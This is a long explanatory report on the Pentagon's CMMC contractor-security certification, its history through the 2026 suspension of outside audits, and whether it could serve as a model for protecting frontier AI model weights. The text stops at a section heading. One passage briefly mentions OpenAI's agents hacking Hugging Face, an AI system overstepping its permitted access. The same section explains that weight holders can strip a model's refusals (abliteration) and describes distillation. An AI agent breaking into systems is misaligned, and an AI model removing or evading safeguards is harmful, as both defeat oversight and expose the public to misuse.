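# The Pentagon's contractor cybersecurity certification (CMMC) as a model for securing AI model weights

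## What CMMC certifies and why model weights need protecting

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a US Department of Defense program for checking that private companies protect the sensitive information they handle on the department's behalf. Companies bidding for contracts that involve such information must show that their computer systems meet a fixed list of security requirements. They assess themselves for the less sensitive information, but the rules call for an outside assessor for most of the more sensitive information. The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, but the CMMC regulation keeps the older name.

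CMMC was developed with weapon drawings and machine shops in mind. It matters to artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold those models' weights, the learned numbers that make them work. A thief could use the weights almost immediately.

### Security as a condition of sale

About 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department with everything from weapon systems to maintenance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Roughly three quarters of them are small businesses. Their contracts put government information on many private networks, and US intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign states were targeting the companies to get it.

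The information comes in two grades. Federal contract information is information that the government provides, or the company generates, under a contract and that is not meant for public release, excluding trivial details such as payment information. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to handle with special safeguards. CUI does not include classified material, which has its own, stricter system.

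Engineering drawings are an everyday example of CUI, and they show why it spreads through the supply chain. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that her company cannot redact a drawing for a heat-treatment supplier without removing details essential to making the part, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The small supplier therefore receives the whole drawing, and its network also needs protecting. The Department of Defense warns in its CMMC guidance that losing such information from the supply chain can undercut the country's technical advantages and significantly raise the risk to national security.

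According to GAO, CUI does not include information that a company keeps in its own systems if that information neither came from a federal agency nor was created for one. A model that an AI company trains for its own customers would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however dangerous the model might be in the wrong hands.

The Defense Department has no general authority over how private companies run their computers, but it can set security requirements in the contracts it offers them. Its standard clauses are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the government-wide purchasing rules, and its contracting officers put the relevant ones into each contract. A company can decline the work, but if it signs, it must comply with the clauses and pass the security terms down to any subcontractor that will handle the information.

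The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that hold CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology document with 110 security requirements on matters such as access control, staff training and incident response. Companies that hold only federal contract information must meet 15 basic requirements under a government-wide clause.

### Promises that nobody checked

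An interim rule printed in the Federal Register (2015) gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to meet the 110 requirements, after industry representatives told the department that they needed more time. From then on the department relied largely on the contractors' word. Under the contract provision *Compliance with Safeguarding Covered Defense Information Controls* (2016), a company "represents that it will implement" NIST SP 800-171 by submitting an offer. A bidder that wanted to depart from a requirement had to explain itself in writing and get approval from the department's chief information officer, but the provision required no evidence from a bidder that promised to meet them all. Darneille (2017) wrote in *DoD Issues New Guidance for Selected Portions of DFARS 252.204-7012*, a law firm bulletin, that contractors would "self-attest".

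The arrangement lasted about eight years, according to SecurityWeek's *CMMC Live*. In 2019 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements, and GAO traces CMMC to that finding. The new program was meant to supply the missing check. Its two lower levels added no security requirements, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) describes CMMC as a means of verifying requirements that already bound contractors.

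Contractors did risk a penalty for false self-attestation. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and a contractor that bills while misstating its security can fall under it. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November 2026 settlement with two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The Justice Department alleged that the companies lacked required security plans for substantial parts of the period from January 2018 to October 2024 and submitted inaccurate assessments of their own compliance. It also alleged that for some twenty months they stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the required standard.

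These are allegations that the parties settled, and the government did not identify a specific cyberattack or data breach. The Inspector General's finding is better evidence than one case of how common such failures are, but the case shows how late a penalty can come. The alleged failures ran for almost seven years, and the payment came two years after they ended. The payment may deter other contractors, but it cannot retrieve a drawing that someone has already copied. CMMC was meant to check contractors' security before the department awards the contract.

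### Three levels, four phases

CMMC sorts contracts into three levels. The table lists each level as the regulation defines it, including the outside assessments that the department has since suspended.

| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 (all of NIST SP 800-171) | Every three years: the contractor itself, or an accredited private firm if the CUI is defense-related |
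| 3 | CUI tied to the most critical programs | 134 (the same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172) | The Defense Department's own assessors, every three years |

The private firms are called CMMC third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs). The department's own assessors work in the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). Whoever assesses the company, one of its senior officials must also affirm every year that it still complies.

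The required CMMC level depends on the sensitivity of the information, not the size of the company or the price of the contract. The official running a purchase decides how sensitive the data will be, a contracting officer writes the matching level into the invitation to bid, and a bidder must hold that level by the time of the award. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a CMMC status applies to an information system rather than to the whole company, and records that the system reached a minimum score against the list of security requirements. A manufacturer can therefore do its defense work on one network and leave its other computers out of the assessment, as long as they are properly separated from that network and do not help to protect it.

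Level 3 of CMMC comes closest to the problem of protecting an AI model. Its 24 additional requirements address advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-funded adversaries that keep coming back over a long period and adapt to the defenses. Among other things, contractors at this level must run a security operations center around the clock, hunt for intruders who have slipped past existing controls, and have people try to break into their systems at least once a year.

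A CMMC level sets how much security a contract requires, and a phase is the date from which the department starts putting certain levels into contracts. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and introduced self-assessment for Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2, due a year later, would have required a C3PAO assessment for many Level 2 contracts. SecurityWeek reports planned dates of November 2027 for Phase 3, which introduces Level 3, and November 2028 for Phase 4, when the requirements would reach all applicable contracts.

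A contractor could therefore be at Level 2 in Phase 1, and many are. Stopping Phase 2 removes the outside assessor at Level 2 but leaves all 110 requirements in place.

### What a thief gets from a set of weights

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes an AI model's weights as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model has learned. Before training, these numbers are useless. The developer runs vast quantities of text and other data through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this process on a very large number of chips. The final weights are the product of the money spent on chips and electricity, the collected data and much of the researchers' skill. Running the finished model means feeding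 an input through the weights, which takes software and some powerful hardware, but far less hardware than training.

Someone who steals the drawing of a turbine blade still has to build the factory, whereas someone who steals model weights has the finished product for roughly the cost of copying a very large file. The theft leaves the developer's own copy intact. The thief doesn't get the training data or the methods that will produce the next model, and the stolen weights lose value as the field advances. But the thief can keep training them and adapt them for other purposes.

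Someone who steals the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep their leading models closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and never have access to the weights. The company can watch for misuse and cut people off, as Anthropic did after discovering that customers had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It can't cut off someone running the model on their own machine. The model's built-in refusals don't help much either, because a person with the weights can alter them until the refusals stop, a technique known as abliteration. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, are "effectively meaningless". The same applies to stolen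 weights, because removing the safeguards doesn't require the developer's permission.

Open-weight models are also the best reason to doubt that all model weights need strong protection. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged that the risks were real but argued that defenders need capable models too. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on closed ones kept blocking the work. A thief who steals a closed model gains roughly its advantage over the best model anyone can download, and Chinese developers have been shrinking that advantage. If it disappeared, so would most of the case for guarding weights. For now the strongest closed models are still ahead.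 Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the open-weight Kimi K3, concedes that its model trails the top ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Governments trying to catch up in AI are the most obvious groups that would want model weights, but armed groups or criminals might also want a model without refusals. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, raised both possibilities in letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights illegally. Alper wrote in the Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that only a few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public by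 late November 2026. But a developer may not notice that someone has copied a file, and one that does notice has little reason to announce it, which is presumably why Khanna had to ask.

American companies do complain about a different kind of copying, distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to a great many prompts and trains its own model to imitate them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, which makes distillation hard to stop. A joint report issued in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Beijing rejects the accusation.

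Distillation uses the answers a model gives to ordinary queries, so even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it. Any certification for weight security therefore has to be justified by the danger of weight theft, which has hardly any public cases so far but would cause a much larger loss if it happened.

Could a scheme modeled on CMMC make frontier developers' weights harder to steal, and which parts of it would be worth copying? The Defense Department suspended CMMC's outside audits on 13 July 2026, and they had not resumed by late November. Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense policy act still directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and build that framework onto CMMC.

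## How CMMC was written, cut back and suspended, 2019 to 2026

The Defense Department has designed CMMC twice and halted it twice, both times before outside audits became a general condition of winning defense work. The audits were supposed to replace contractors' own assurances that they comply, but they have never operated at full scale. The 110 security requirements for CUI have barely changed since 2019, and most of the argument has been about who checks compliance and how many exceptions to allow.

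### A certificate for every contractor

Department officials began presenting CMMC to contractors in 2019, the year of the Inspector General's finding. Katie Arrington, then a cybersecurity official in the department's acquisition office, led the work. Under her plan, an independent assessor would examine each company before it could win a contract.

Section 1648 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2020 directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for contractors' cybersecurity by 1 February 2020, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The department had already circulated drafts of its model when the act became law in late December 2019, so Congress was mostly backing a design under way rather than ordering a new one. As the rule summarizes it, the mandate requires a framework but does not specifically require outside audits,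 which may help explain why the department later felt free to suspend the audits without asking for a new law.

The department published version 1.0 on 31 January 2020, one day before the deadline. It had five levels. Level 1 had 17 security practices, which were the 15 basic requirements for federal contract information, counted differently. Level 3, the minimum for companies holding CUI, had 130: the 110 in NIST SP 800-171 and 20 from other sources. Level 5, for companies facing the most capable attackers, had 171. From Level 2 upward, companies also had to show that they had made the practices habitual, for example with written policies, hence the word "maturity" in the program's name.

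Every company except those selling only off-the-shelf products needed a certificate from an accredited private assessor, even if it held nothing more sensitive than federal contract information. A company that missed a single practice could not get a certificate by promising to fix the problem later. To run the system, the department signed an agreement in March 2020 with a new private accreditation body, which has done business as the Cyber AB since June 2022, according to GAO.

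On 29 September 2020 the department published an interim rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It came into force on 30 November. From then on, companies that had to follow NIST SP 800-171 had to score themselves against its 110 requirements and enter the result in a department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, before they could win a contract. The rule also added a contract clause for CMMC, which the department planned to apply to a limited number of contracts at first and to all of them from October 2025.

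The self-scores have outlasted everything else in that rule. Companies had to post a score, and although they could inflate it, the Justice Department can use a false score against them.

### Three levels and fewer audits

Contractors, especially small ones, objected to version 1.0 at once. They complained about the price of certification and about extra practices that no other federal agency asked for. The department opened an internal review in March 2021, two months after the Biden administration took office, and announced version 2.0 in November. It said it wanted to lower costs for small businesses, bring CMMC into line with existing federal standards, and give contractors more confidence in the assessors. GAO attributes the change to concerns about the complexity of the first framework.

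Version 2.0 dropped the 20 practices that CMMC had added at the level for CUI, leaving the 110 that contractors already had to follow. It also dropped the requirement that companies prove their practices were habitual. The five levels were cut to three by removing Levels 2 and 4, because those had mostly served as steps toward the levels above them.

The changes to assessment were larger. Companies at Level 1 would assess themselves every year. At Level 2, outside assessors would check companies for the contracts that mattered most to national security, and companies would assess themselves for the rest. The department's own staff would take over assessments at Level 3. A company could win a contract with some requirements unmet if it had a dated plan to meet them, called a plan of action and milestones. Senior officials could waive the certificate requirement for a particular purchase.

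CMMC's current rules on remediation plans are looser than those in version 1.0 but stricter than what came before CMMC. Guidance that the Department of Defense issued in 2017 let a contractor leave requirements unmet as long as it had written down how and when it would meet them, and set no limit on how late that date could be. Under the terms the department now publishes, a company at Level 2 must close its plan within 180 days, and a company at Level 1 may not use one.

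A waiver removes the certification requirement from a purchase but leaves the underlying security requirements in place. No outside party then checks that the company meets them. GAO warned in March 2026 that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose. Waivers would also not fix the problem that made them necessary.

A month after the rewrite, GAO reported on how the department had developed the program. After interviewing officials, contractors, trade groups and research centers, it recommended that the department communicate better with industry, plan how to judge whether the pilot worked, and measure the program's results. The department eventually acted on all three recommendations, but the pilot never ran as planned. The department had stopped its trial contracts with version 2.0 and said that it would not include a CMMC level in any contract until it had finished a full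 rulemaking. The rulemaking took four years, during which contractors continued to score themselves.

### Rules for the program and rules for the contracts

The department needed two sets of rules. One, in the national defense part of the federal code, sets up the program, including its levels, assessors and scoring. The other changes the purchasing regulations to give contracting officers a clause to put in contracts. Until both existed, a company could hold a certificate, but the department could not require one in a contract.

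The department proposed the program rule on 26 December 2023 and took comments for 60 days. The nonprofit research organization MITRE (2024), which several government bodies have assessed for security under different frameworks, called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors comply with the main DFARS clause. It pointed to the number and nature of intrusions since 2017, the year by which contractors had to meet all 110 requirements. The intrusions are fair evidence that contractors' promises did not protect the data, but weaker evidence that audits would have, since hardly any contractor had been through a CMMC audit.

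The department published the final program rule on 15 October 2024, with some concessions. It extended Phase 1 from six months to a year, which gave companies and assessors more time. It also dropped a proposal that would have required many of the outside IT firms contractors use to get their own certificates.

The department estimated for that rule that version 2.0 would free nearly two thirds of contractors from the outside assessment version 1.0 had required, but that about 19 in 20 companies holding CUI would still need one. It expected about 63 percent of companies to need only a Level 1 self-assessment, about 2 percent to assess themselves at Level 2, about 35 percent to need a private assessor and around 1 percent to reach Level 3. Letting some Level 2 companies assess themselves had looked like a large retreat from outside audits in 2021, but by 2024 it had become a small exception.

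The contract rule followed on 10 September 2025, after a proposed version in August 2024. The new clause has a blank where the contracting officer writes the level that the contract requires (Federal Register, 2025). Subcontractors must also file their self-assessment results and regular affirmations of compliance, so that the prime contractor is not the only company answerable for the subcontractors below it. The rule kept the exemption for purchases of purely off-the-shelf products, which dated from the first version of CMMC.

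Phase 1 began two months later, on 10 November 2025, under the second Trump administration and six years after the department first presented the idea. Four months into the phase, GAO found that the department's plans had six of seven elements of a sound strategy. The department had not worked out how it would handle outside factors, such as a shortage of private assessors. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to do so, but suspended the assessments before the fix would have been needed.

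### Thirteenth of July 2026

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, announced on 13 July 2026 that Phase 2 would not start on 10 November. Troutman Pepper Locke's law firm analysis *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that under the implementing memo, program managers may now ask only for self-assessments, at Level 1 or Level 2. Contracts and invitations to bid that already called for a C3PAO or DIBCAC assessment had to be amended to remove it.

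The department said it made the decision because the cost of compliance, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated regulatory timelines all stood in the way of expanding the industrial base quickly. Davies tied the decision to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's plans for reviving American manufacturing. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports her saying that many small businesses were leaving defense work because of the program's bureaucracy. The Small Business Administration, whose cost estimates she relied on, publicly praised the decision.

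A shortage of private assessors cannot by itself explain why Level 3 was halted, because the department's own staff do those assessments. But a company must hold a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO before DIBCAC will assess it for Level 3, so Level 3 could hardly have continued without Level 2.

The department has not repealed the program rule or the contract clauses, as the accounting firm BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026) stresses, and CMMC could come back in much the same form. Companies must still meet all 110 requirements, report cyber incidents, use cloud providers that meet the required standard and post their scores. For the interim, the department also pointed companies to "Brilliant at the Basics", a list of ten priorities for office and factory systems. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes the list as a practical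 benchmark, alongside self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments.

The purchasing regulations that contracting officers follow still contained the original schedule. So on 3 September John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contract pricing and acquisition policy, issued a class deviation, an order under which contracting officers depart from the regulations for a category of contracts without the regulations being amended. According to MeriTalk, it requires them to remove third-party assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts while keeping the baseline security duties.

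The deviation made the suspension binding, and it may also have settled a worry from the summer. In August, Summit 7, which sells CMMC compliance services, claimed in its *Weekly CUI Hotline Q&A* (2026) that some contractors handling CUI no longer had to report anything about their security, because officials were leaving the CMMC clause out of solicitations. The September order kept the Phase 1 self-assessments. It is unclear whether every contracting officer has applied the order that way, and a small company would have little reason to complain if one had not.

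The department took almost six years to get from the announcement of CMMC to the first contracts under the final rules, with two proposed rules and public comment on each. It stopped the audits with only a press announcement and a memo. This difference matters to anyone hoping to build weight security onto such a scheme, because a developer that spends heavily on preparing for an audit bears the loss if the audit is cancelled.

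### The task force and what it found

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force along with the suspension and gave it 60 days. It first met within the week. Its members came from the department's acquisition, intelligence and security, and information technology offices, its legal, public affairs and legislative affairs staff, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name the members or say how many there were, but she promised to make their report public. The offices she listed included the Small Business Administration, which represents small businesses, but none that represents the assessors.

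The task force also started with its direction already set. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that its mandate was to recommend a framework that replaces costly third-party compliance models with something more scalable. A request for information issued alongside it asked contractors how the department might use commercial security products, make better use of self-attestation and simplify the requirements. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which speaks for small firms within the government, relayed the request's stated purpose, which was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller and nontraditional companies. But the request also asked how to lower the barriers without weakening the protection of federal data, and what would make companies more resilient to attack.

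More than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, arrived by the deadline of 14 August. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that Davies said people, not AI, were reading them. About 3,000 more people came to meetings around the country. Davies said at a conference on 9 September that more than half of the respondents favored putting the program on hold and "seeking some level of reform". That majority is hard to interpret because it combines support for the pause with support for reform, and even the program's defenders want some reform. People who write to the government about a regulation also tend to be those it has hurt. Some responses came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance, which pooled the views of many members, so a majority of responses may not represent a majority of contractors.

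Davies concluded from the responses that "compliance doesn't equal security". She argued that an assessment records a company's state on one day while attackers keep adapting, so checking ought to be continuous. She also concluded that CMMC protects data but does not address how to keep a production line running through a cyberattack. She acknowledged that assessors had asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and said the department still had to resolve that.

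The 60 days ended on 11 September. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with long-standing problems in the program. Two accounts indicate that the review was heading toward clearer marking of CUI. In a LinkedIn post that Harper quotes, the chief information officer's staff wrote that contractors and defense leaders saw the government's inconsistent marking as a primary difficulty, and that respondents wanted program offices to mark documents with more discipline. MeriTalk reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that the task force had concluded that clearer marking had the most potential to reduce the number of companies facing certification costs.

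If Lattie's account is right, the task force found a remedy that doesn't require the department to give up outside assessment, although the task force's mandate pointed toward doing so. Better marking would shrink the set of companies that hold CUI, and the department could then keep outside assessors for those that remain.

### After the deadline passed

Phase 2 did not begin on 10 November 2026. The program stayed in Phase 1, and at the hearing eight days later the witnesses described the pause as continuing. They did not ask Congress to abolish the requirements. "The answer is not to lower the bar," Lattie said, adding that "the threat is real". He and another witness, the head of an IT reseller, proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could handle sensitive files without building their own protected networks. Gil Cisneros, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, urged the department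 to focus on the risks that warrant protection and to make the safeguards affordable.

Enforcement has continued through the suspension. The settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace came on 3 November, a week before Phase 2 would have begun. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026), from a support center for defense businesses, explains that each signed affirmation is a statement to the government, so enforcement now depends more heavily on whether those statements are true. Without outside assessors, the Justice Department has one fewer way to find false ones.

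Market pressure has replaced some of the official pressure. According to DefenseScoop, contractors were hurrying to get certified before November when the suspension came. Many kept going. In a Redspin survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), 78.2 percent of respondents were still working toward certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, while 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed down. Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and another 39.5 percent had not decided.

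Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and companies that answer its survey are probably more committed to certification than most. The prime contractors' answers are more informative than the headline figure, because a large manufacturer has its own reasons to want subcontractors checked and can insist on it whatever the department does. But a large share, 39.5 percent, were undecided, and the survey was done in the summer, when the pause was new and companies expected it to end.

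### Dilution or correction

CMMC's defenders tend to see each change since 2020 as a weakening, while the department has presented each as a fix. The versions should be compared separately on how much security they require and how it is checked. The shares in the table are the department's estimates or follow from the rules, and they exclude companies that sell only off-the-shelf products.

| Version | Levels | Requirements for CUI | Share of companies needing an outside audit | Exceptions |
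|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (January 2020) | 5 | 130, rising to 171 at the top level | All | None for unmet requirements |
| 2.0 as announced (November 2021) | 3 | 110, with more at the top level | Some companies at Level 2 and all at Level 3 | Remediation plans and waivers |
| Program rule (October 2024) | 3 | 110, rising to 134 at the top level | About 36 percent | Remediation plans closed within 180 days; waivers |
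| Suspension (July 2026) | 2 in use | 110 | None, apart from selected government assessments | Remediation plans closed within 180 days |

The 2021 cut to the requirements is the easiest to defend. The 20 extra practices had never bound anyone outside a planned pilot, and some of the maturity demands would have produced more paperwork than protection. Cuts of this kind are still largely uncontroversial. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the task force that it supported removing needless cost, duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations. Some in industry want to go further. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the association, which represents universities' technology staff, asked for more flexible security requirements and better access to the department's experts. That would change what a company has to do, and so far the department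 has not agreed to it.

Letting Level 1 companies assess themselves removed more audits than any other change before 2026, since it affected nearly two thirds of contractors. The department argued that federal contract information does not justify the expense of an audit. Self-assessment had failed before, as the Cyber AB points out, but that failure concerned CUI, which is more sensitive. The Inspector General's 2019 audit examined how contractors protected CUI on their own networks, so it provides little evidence about whether a lawn-care company can be trusted to follow 15 basic rules. Based on the sources, the change reasonably matched effort to risk.

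The suspension is different because it brings back self-assessment for the information that the Inspector General found contractors were failing to protect. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, published in August 2026, Arrington, who by then had also served as the department's chief information officer and left, argued that this was "not the moment to loosen the standard". The Cyber AB argued that nothing can replace third-party verification, citing its own experience of meeting the 110 requirements and passing an outside assessment. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Arrington built the program and the Cyber AB holds the department's contract to run its accreditation, but that doesn't make the Inspector General's finding less true.

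Davies's criticism of CMMC's point-in-time checks is sound, but it applies equally to her replacement. The interim arrangement keeps the three-year timetable at Level 2, and the only difference is that it no longer requires an independent assessment. More frequent checks or automatic monitoring would address her criticism. The department has said that it wants continuous checking but has not yet said who would do it. Her point about production lines is a reason to add requirements for factory equipment, but not to drop audits of how companies protect data. It also has little bearing on AI developers, whose weights are data.

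The department's strongest argument is cost, because certification does not improve security when its cost drives a supplier out of defense work. How strong the argument is depends on estimates of what certification costs a small firm, and the argument would matter much less for a handful of large AI companies than for a machine shop with five employees.

For CUI, the suspension has weakened the checking but left the requirements unchanged. Summit 7's claim that it took contractors back ten years is too strong. In 2016 a company promised compliance by bidding. Today it has to post a score, a named senior official has to vouch for that score every year, and the Justice Department has shown that it will sue over false ones. But these measures punish a company only after the event.

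The suspension may have stopped an improvement to the requirements. CMMC uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which NIST has replaced with Revision 3. According to Summit 7, a rule that would have moved contractors to Revision 3 had reached the chief information officer but went no further after the suspension. Other agencies would then adopt Revision 3 for their contractors while the Defense Department stayed with Revision 2. This account comes from one vendor that earns money from compliance work, so it deserves some caution.

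Suspending the Level 3 assessment also suspends the 24 requirements that Level 3 adds against advanced persistent threats, unless a program office writes equivalent terms into an individual contract. The 110 requirements bind contractors through the older DFARS clause, with or without CMMC, but the additional 24 have no such clause and reach a contract through a CMMC Level 3 designation, which program managers may no longer use. Phase 3 would not have introduced Level 3 generally until November 2027, so few companies have lost protections they already had. But the 24 requirements are meant for the kind of attacker most likely to want a frontier model's weights, and they depended entirely on a part of the program that the department could suspend by memo.

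## Deciding what must be protected and which companies are covered

A certification scheme must define which companies it covers and which of their systems its rules apply to. CMMC bases both on government information. It applies to a contractor once the contractor receives federal contract information or CUI, or creates some for the department, and it then covers each computer the information moves to. This suits a machine shop working from the department's drawings, but not an AI developer, whose most dangerous file, the model weights, did not come from the government. In Section 1513, Congress instead tied the duty to the department's purchase of an AI system.

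### Drawing the boundary

Suppose a machine shop wins a subcontract for a landing-gear part, and the customer sends a drawing marked as CUI. Before anyone can assess the shop, the owner has to trace where the drawing goes. An engineer saves it to a server, opens it on a workstation, uses it to write a cutting program, and loads that program onto a machine tool. Someone prints a copy for the shop floor. Overnight, the backup software copies the server.

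Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the shop then sorts its equipment into five categories for a Level 2 assessment.

| Category | Example in the shop | What happens at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets, which store, process or transmit CUI | The server and the engineer's workstation | The assessor checks them against all 110 requirements |
| Security protection assets, which guard the CUI systems | The firewall | The assessor checks the requirements relevant to the protection they provide |
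| Contractor risk managed assets, which could handle CUI but which company policy keeps clear of it | The office manager's computer on the same network | The company documents how it manages them, and the assessor may spot-check |
| Specialized assets, which the company cannot fully secure | The machine tool's controller | The company documents them in its security plan |
| Out-of-scope assets, which cannot handle CUI and do not protect it | An accounting computer on a separate network | Nothing |

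Companies save money by moving equipment out of scope. If the drawing sits on the shop's main network, nearly every computer in the building either handles CUI or could. The shop can instead build an enclave, a separate network with its own server, accounts and firewall, and keep drawings only there. If the shop has 60 computers and only eight people need the drawings, the enclave might contain a dozen machines, and the assessor could ignore the other 48.

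Virtual desktops can shrink the boundary further. The drawing stays on a protected server, and the engineer views it on an ordinary laptop, which receives only an image of the server's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. If the company sets up the laptop so it cannot save or copy CUI, the laptop is also out of scope.

An enclave protects drawings only while they stay inside it. An employee who forwards one to an ordinary mailbox has extended the boundary to include that mailbox, probably without noticing. The certificate also covers less than customers may assume, since ransomware could shut down the shop's payroll and order book while the enclave remained fully compliant.

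Some of these exclusions do not apply at Level 3, where the department's assessors treat a computer that could handle CUI as though it did. They also check specialized equipment, for which a Level 2 assessor would rely on the company's own documentation. The Level 3 boundary can be smaller than the company's Level 2 boundary but cannot extend beyond it.

### Too many marks, or none

A contractor cannot draw a boundary around CUI without knowing which documents are CUI. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, small contractors told the House Small Business Subcommittee on Contracting and Infrastructure that the department often does not make this clear. According to MeriTalk, witnesses said that inconsistent markings lead companies to secure entire data packages, and the systems that handle them, when only a small part needs protection.

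Allison Giddens, the manufacturer from Georgia, argued that the government could not expect contractors to protect information properly if it had not identified what needed protection. She asked agencies to mark CUI accurately at the source. She also wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government questions directly and get answers by a set deadline. A small supplier usually gets its drawings from a larger contractor, which may not know why a document carries a mark and has little to gain by challenging it.

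Officials have an incentive to mark too much information as CUI. An official who marks a routine document bears none of the cost, while one who fails to mark a sensitive drawing may get the blame. A contractor in doubt also has reason to overprotect, because the Justice Department can sue over a false statement about compliance. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy wrote to the Pentagon in August, asking it to establish which contracts really involve CUI before applying CMMC to them, according to 商傳媒's *五角大廈資安合規成本上看35萬美元 美國小型承包商叫苦* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the hearing.

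The witnesses all had a financial interest in a smaller program, but their complaint matches what the department's own staff reported from the summer's consultation. Giddens thought the shared online workspaces her fellow witnesses proposed could also limit how much information companies keep after bidding. The workspaces would not eliminate printed drawings on the shop floor.

AI developers would escape most of this confusion because they make the weights themselves and can list the files. They would still have to settle which versions count. During training, a developer saves intermediate copies, called checkpoints. Afterward it may produce compressed copies that need less computing power to run, versions adapted to particular customers, and smaller models trained to imitate the large one. A compressed copy may be nearly as useful to a thief as the original, while an early checkpoint may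 be almost worthless. If the rule refers only to "the model", each developer will decide these cases for itself. If it covers every version of every model, developers will spend heavily on guarding files that nobody wants, which would repeat the over-marking of CUI.

### Why the CUI trigger misses the weights

A frontier developer normally trains a model with its own money, on data it collected, before the Defense Department buys anything. The weights are therefore the developer's property and normally fall outside controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the duty to protect them does not apply.

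There are exceptions. If the department pays a developer to adapt a model using CUI, the adapted weights could also be CUI, because the company made them for the government. Weights trained on classified data would fall under the stricter rules for classified material. The government also treats proprietary business information that companies entrust to it as CUI, so the department's copy of the weights could be CUI even though the identical file on the developer's servers is not.

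CMMC can also cover model weights by accident. If defense staff type CUI into a model, the servers that process their questions come into scope, and the 110 requirements would then protect the copy of the weights on those servers. But the developer would have the same reason as the machine shop to build an enclave, a separate environment for defense users that leaves its other servers out of the assessment.

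The enclave works for the machine shop because only a few employees need the drawing. If the shop sends the drawing to a supplier, the drawing keeps its CUI label, and the supplier has to protect it too. A developer's weights have no such label, and the developer needs copies wherever it serves its commercial customers, so putting one copy in an enclave does not protect the others.

CMMC's method for setting scope is still worth keeping. A developer could trace its weights as the shop traces its drawing, from the training cluster to storage, testing, backups and the servers that answer customers, then add the systems that protect those places, such as the software that manages administrators' accounts. It could let most researchers query the model through an internal service, much as the virtual desktop lets an engineer view a drawing without having a copy of the file. But these scope rules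 would apply only if the requirement that triggers them covered model weights.

### What Congress ordered in Section 1513

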